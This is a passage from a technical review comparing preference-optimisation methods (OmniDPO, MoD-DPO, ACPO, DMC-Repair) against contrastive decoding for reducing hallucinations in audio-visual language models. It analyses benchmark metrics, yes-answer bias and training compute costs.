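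The training settings may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for Qwen2.5-Omni and $10^{-5}$ for MiniCPM-o. Chaubey and colleagues report $3 \times 10^{-7}$ for their own method. If they used the same rate for OmniDPO, each step would have been about a third as large as in Chen and colleagues' training for Qwen2.5-Omni and a thirtieth as large for MiniCPM-o, although Chaubey and colleagues made four passes over the data.

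When Chaubey and colleagues trained MoD-DPO++ only on ordinary clips, its AVHBench average fell from 80.4% to 76.7%, less than a point above the 75.9% that OmniDPO's loss achieved with both ordinary and mismatched clips. Much of MoD-DPO++'s lead therefore comes from training on mismatched clips, which apparently helped less with OmniDPO's loss.

Neither retest repeats the original experiment exactly. An exact repeat would require OmniDPO's own preference pairs, the original training settings and a second group to measure the model before and after training.

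### Two meanings of precision and recall

Chaubey and colleagues use "precision" to mean perception accuracy and "recall" to mean hallucination resistance, which are not the usual definitions. The confusion may come from the AVHBench paper, where Kim and colleagues describe the two measures as the shares of correct answers "with 'Yes' or 'No' responses, respectively", although the numbers in their tables follow the usual definitions.

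The next table applies both definitions to the two groups' scores for the unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni on sounds. The choice of definition also changes F1.

| | Chen and colleagues | Chaubey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.6% | 77.4% |
| Usual precision | 60.8% | 70.3% |
| Usual recall | 98.8% | 94.9% |
| Usual F1 | 75.3% | 80.8% |
| "Precision" in MoD-DPO | 98.8% | 94.9% |
| "Recall" in MoD-DPO | 36.4% | 59.8% |
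| "F1" in MoD-DPO | 53.2% | 73.4% |

By either definition of F1, the model did clearly better in Chaubey and colleagues' tests, even though its published score there was slightly lower (73.4%, compared with 75.3%).

### Better perception or fewer yes answers

OmniDPO's results on visible things show how a large gain can combine better perception with greater caution. The percentages that Chen and colleagues published for Qwen2.5-Omni correspond to these numbers of answers:

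| | Yes, before | No, before | Yes, after | No, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thing is visible | 503 | 65 | 447 | 121 |
| Thing is not visible | 229 | 339 | 56 | 512 |

Before training, the model answered yes 732 times, and 503 of those answers were correct, a precision of 68.7%. After training, it answered yes 503 times, and 447 were correct, raising precision to 88.9%. It made 173 fewer false reports but missed 56 more things that were there, so recall fell from 88.6% to 78.7%.

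Caution alone can raise accuracy, because a model that answers yes less often drops its least certain yes answers first, and many of those are wrong. Under the usual assumptions behind d′, greater caution could have raised the untrained model's accuracy to at most about 76.5%. Accuracy after training was 84.4%, so roughly eight of the ten points gained came from telling visible and absent things apart more reliably. Even so, the trained model's d′ of 2.09 was no higher than the 2.11 that Chaubey and colleagues measured without any training.

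For sounds, the same calculation is less favourable. With the best possible readiness to answer yes, the untrained model would have scored about 83%, higher than the 77.5% it reached after training. This estimate is rough because the model missed so few sounds that a few different answers could change it.

Research on images has tested this kind of explanation directly. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) replaced the correction in contrastive decoding with a single constant, added to the model's preference for yes on every POPE question. The constant more than doubled the odds of a yes answer and used no information about the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 85.49% without any correction, 85.89% with the best contrastive method and 86.86% with the constant. The comparison slightly favours the constant, because it was chosen using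 the same questions on which it was tested.

Such a shift improves accuracy only if it brings the share of yes answers closer to the correct share. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) reports both a gain and a loss in accuracy with VCD. On random questions about COCO images, VCD raised the share of yes answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about GQA images, VCD raised the share from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

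*BTS* (2026) found a similar pattern for one contrastive correction. On POPE's adversarial questions, the correction changed three answers from no to yes for every one it changed from yes to no, and the number of false yes answers rose from 141 to 220.

A similar control would be useful for preference training. Researchers could add a constant to the original model's score for "yes", choose that constant using separate questions, and check whether the preference-trained model still does better.

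### Evidence from other kinds of test

Some results cannot be explained by models answering "yes" less often. ACPO improved descriptions of clips with swapped soundtracks, and DMC-Repair reduced the picture's influence on answers about sound.

Chaubey and colleagues also measured how the log-probability of the correct answer changed when they corrupted one input. On AVHBench's questions about visible things, corrupting the picture lowered it by an average of 1.50 before MoD-DPO++ training and 2.48 after. Corrupting the sound, which is irrelevant to these questions, lowered it by 1.09 before training and 0.25 after, so the correct answer kept about a third of its probability before training and about four-fifths after. This is good evidence that the model relied less on the sound, but training had rewarded this pattern, so a kind of corruption not used in training would be a stronger test.

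Improvement on yes-or-no questions does not guarantee better descriptions. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Video-LLaMA on AVHBench-style questions, then had it describe videos from another collection, VAST. GPT-4 rated the accuracy of the descriptions at 2.58 out of 10, down from 4.04 before fine-tuning. The rating rose to 5.09 only when they also trained the model on audio recordings paired with text, to improve its processing of sound.

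DMC-Repair's results on AVHBench show that the direction of the changes is not enough to judge a method. After repair and reinforcement learning, the model had changed almost three times as many answers from no to yes as from yes to no on questions about sounds, much as in *BTS*. But 69% of the new yes answers were right, and so were 64% of the new no answers. The published scores imply that d′ rose from about 0.6 to 1.2, so the model got better at telling which things were making a sound. Its final d′ was still well below the 1.9 that three other groups' scores imply for the original Qwen2.5-Omni.

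## The computational cost of preference optimisation

Preference optimisation takes a lot of computation during training but adds none when the model answers a question. Contrastive decoding needs no training but runs the model extra times for every answer. Which method uses less computation overall depends largely on how many questions the model will answer.

### What one training step requires

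For each answer pair, DPO requires the probabilities of both answers under the model being trained and under its reference model. Computing them takes four forward passes, each processing the clip, the question and one answer. Two backward passes through the trained model, one per answer, then compute how each parameter should change. The reference model needs no backward pass because it is frozen.

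As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass takes twice as many. Suppose a short clip, a question and an answer add up to 2,000 tokens. One forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model then takes 2 × 7 billion × 2,000, or 2.8 × 10¹³ operations. Training on one DPO pair takes as much computation as eight forward passes, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ operations.

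Memory is often the tighter limit. A common set-up stores weights and gradients in two bytes each, while the optimiser Adam keeps a more precise copy of every weight and two running averages of its gradient. For 7 billion parameters, this adds up as follows:

| Stored item | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 14 GB |
| Optimiser state | 12 | 84 GB |
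| Reference model | 2 | 14 GB |
| All | 18 | 126 GB |

An H100, the GPU (graphics processor) used in most of these experiments, usually has 80 GB of memory. The backward pass also needs intermediate results from the forward pass, which take up more memory for longer clips. Chen and colleagues updated every parameter and spread OmniDPO's training over eight H100s.

### Extra passes for corrupted clips

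An input pair also requires computing the probability of the chosen answer given a corrupted clip. OmniDPO has two input pairs, one with a noisy picture and one with noisy sound. Together they double the computation in each step, even though they reuse the passes over the intact clip. MoD-DPO scores both answers on two corrupted clips but holds those predictions fixed, so it needs extra forward passes but no extra backward passes. MoD-DPO++ also runs the reference model on the question alone to compute its penalty against the language prior.

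Chaubey and colleagues list the passes for each method. The last column converts them to forward passes, counting each backward pass as two.

| Method | Forward, trained model | Forward, reference | Backward | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| OmniDPO | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| MoD-DPO | 6 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| MoD-DPO++ | 6 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

Most of this work is repetition. If the answer takes up 30 of the 2,000 tokens, plain DPO processes the other 1,970 twice, once for each answer. Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, avoid this by putting both answers after a single copy of the prompt and preventing the second answer from drawing on the first. With $p$ prompt tokens and $c$ tokens per answer, the ideal speed-up is

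$$\frac{2(p+c)}{p+2c} = \frac{2 \times 2{,}000}{2{,}030} \approx 1.97.$$

Speed-ups on six text datasets ranged from 1.1 to 1.5 times, with the largest gains on long examples. Omni-modal training should benefit more than most, because audio and video clips make the prompts long and yes-or-no questions have short answers.

Two sequences can share computation only up to the first token that differs. Qwen2.5-Omni alternates picture and sound every two seconds, so a clip and a copy with a noisy soundtrack can share almost no computation. Two answers to the same version of a clip can share the computation for that clip. MoD-DPO has two answers for each version and could save almost half of its computation this way. OmniDPO has only one answer for each corrupted clip and could save about a quarter. Chaubey and colleagues count a separate pass for every answer, so they presumably did not share computation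 between answers.

### Training time on eight H100s

Chaubey and colleagues also report how much computation it took to train each method until its loss stopped falling. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Method | Hours | Steps | Operations (10¹⁸) | Operations per step (10¹⁵) | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 4.3 | 5,000 | 13.75 | 2.75 | 3.1 |
| OmniDPO | 3.0 | 3,000 | 16.53 | 5.51 | 3.6 |
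| MoD-DPO | 2.0 | 1,800 | 7.43 | 4.13 | 4.0 |
| MoD-DPO++ | 1.8 | 1,500 | 7.23 | 4.82 | 4.3 |

The operations per step are in the ratio 8:16:12:14, exactly as in the table of passes, so the totals seem to come from counting passes rather than from measurement. They also include the full clip in MoD-DPO++'s two question-only passes, which overstates its operations by up to a seventh. A step of MoD-DPO++ takes 20% longer than one of OmniDPO despite needing fewer operations, so the hours are a better guide to the resources training needs in practice.

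Chaubey and colleagues developed MoD-DPO, whose advantage in computational cost depends on how many training steps they counted for each method. With one pair per GPU, a step covers eight pairs, so one pass over their 18,112 pairs takes 2,264 steps. They say they trained the rival methods for four passes, or 9,056 steps, and their own for one. In the table, however, they count only 2.2 passes for plain DPO, 1.3 for OmniDPO and 0.7 for MoD-DPO++. Their loss curves extend to about 8,000 steps, so the models behind the benchmark scores probably trained for longer than the table indicates.

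At the same rate per step, full training would have taken 7.8 hours for plain DPO, 9.1 for OmniDPO and 2.7 for MoD-DPO++. OmniDPO would have used 4.6 times as many operations as MoD-DPO++, although Chaubey and colleagues describe the budgets as comparable. More computation therefore does not explain MoD-DPO++'s better scores.

For a single pass over the data, however, plain DPO would need the least computation, at 6.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, compared with 10.9 × 10¹⁸ for MoD-DPO++ and 12.5 × 10¹⁸ for OmniDPO. MoD-DPO++ saves computation only if it needs fewer training steps. The loss curves are weak evidence that it does, because each method minimises a different loss. Benchmark scores at several points during training would show whether it does.

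### Smaller training runs

Two methods that use swapped clips, ACPO and DMC-Repair, need similar or smaller amounts of GPU time:

| Method | Hardware | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACPO | 1 GH200 | 3 | 3 |
| DMC-Repair, whole language model | 4 A800s | 3 | 12 |
| DMC-Repair, LoRA | 4 A800s | 4 | 16 |
| MoD-DPO++ | 8 H100s | 1.8 | 14.4 |

The A800 is considerably slower than the other two GPUs, but all four runs are small. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, the MoD-DPO++ run would cost about $43.

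ACPO needs little compute partly because it uses only 5,000 pairs, once each. Baid and colleagues report that further passes over the data did not help. They also trained only the layer that connects the audio encoder to the language model of Video-LLaMA2. The error signal has to travel back through the whole language model to reach that layer, so the backward pass still takes about half its usual computation. This lowers the computation for an answer pair from the equivalent of eight forward passes to six.

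The memory saving is much larger, because the frozen parameters need no gradients or optimiser state. But training such a small layer can do little to change the language model's priors, and a frozen encoder cannot learn to detect sounds it misses.

LoRA, which Baid and colleagues added for their two other models, also saves mostly memory, because it freezes the original weights and trains added matrices instead. Switching these matrices off recovers the reference model, so training needs no separate copy of it. Ko et al. (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, used LoRA to train a 7-billion-parameter image model on four RTX 4090s, consumer graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each.

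Ma and Lin found that LoRA matched full training of the language model with 148 times fewer trainable parameters but took an hour longer. One likely reason is that they also added LoRA matrices to the two encoders, so the backward pass had to go through those as well. LoRA restricts how far the model can change, which did not matter here but might for a larger change in behaviour.

Another saving is to compute the reference model's scores once, before training, and store them. The reference model then takes up no memory during training, and OmniDPO would need about 19% less computation over four passes through the data. However, the corrupted clips must then stay the same in every pass, and fresh noise might teach the model more. MoD-DPO can store only its reference scores, because its predictions on corrupted clips come from the model being trained and change as it learns.

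Some losses, including those of SimPO and DMC-Repair, need no reference model. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, which takes a quarter less computation than plain DPO. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a study of video captions that describe limb movements, SimPO scored close to DPO on most measures. Without a reference model, the loss does not measure how far the model has moved from its starting point, so the model's general abilities need other safeguards, such as the margin at which DMC-Repair stops training on an example.

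### Data and tuning

The reported hours don't include the time spent making the data. For OmniDPO, two 7-billion-parameter models wrote the answers. Writing two answers about a clip takes roughly two forward passes, compared with 16 to train on the resulting pair once. Checking the data took more work, about 300 hours if each of the two annotators spent a minute on each of the 9,141 examples.

MoD-DPO's data came mostly from GPT-4o. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, so any estimate of the computation used to produce the data is a guess. If GPT-4o processed 5,000 tokens for each of the 10,854 videos and used 100 billion parameters per token, the total would be about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, one and a half times the published figure for training MoD-DPO++.

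Ordinary fine-tuning before DPO can take even more compute. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their video captioner for about 68 hours on eight A100s, or about 544 GPU-hours, nearly 38 times the published figure for MoD-DPO++.

Tuning takes several times as much compute as the final run. Cosgrove and colleagues report results from at least 25 training runs of their audio model, including runs that tested five values of β, six settings for silenced intervals and four noise levels. For their comparisons, Chaubey and colleagues trained at least 14 versions of Qwen2.5-Omni with parts or variants of their loss, not counting the runs that set the strength of each term. At 14.4 GPU-hours each, those 14 would take about 200 GPU-hours. Someone who adopts the published settings avoids most of this computation.

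### When training becomes cheaper than decoding

Chen and colleagues object that contrastive decoding slows down every answer, and they call the cost of their own training moderate. A rough calculation shows how many answers it takes for training to pay off. Let $C$ be the operations spent on training, $k$ the number of extra forward passes that decoding needs per question, $N$ the number of parameters and $T$ the number of tokens. The costs are equal after

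$$Q = \frac{C}{k \times 2NT} = \frac{7.23 \times 10^{18}}{1 \times 2.8 \times 10^{13}} \approx 260{,}000$$

questions. A service that answers 10,000 questions a day would reach that point in 26 days, whereas a researcher who runs a few benchmarks never would.

The estimate assumes that both methods work equally well, that answers are short, and that every operation costs the same in training and in use. It also assumes one extra pass over 2,000 tokens per question. MAD combines four runs of the model, so it needs at least three extra passes. With three, the break-even point falls to about 86,000 questions.

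Including development, with the 14 versions and the guess for GPT-4o's compute, raises $C$ to about 1.1 × 10²⁰. One extra pass per question would use as much compute after about 4 million questions.

Training can't use less computation than a method that reduces the computation needed for each answer. In Ra and colleagues' tests, withholding whichever input the question was not about worked almost as well as their best decoder. Choosing which input to withhold takes only a short pass over the question, and the model then has fewer tokens to process. This works only when one input is enough to answer, so for questions that need both picture and sound, the choice is still between training and extra passes.
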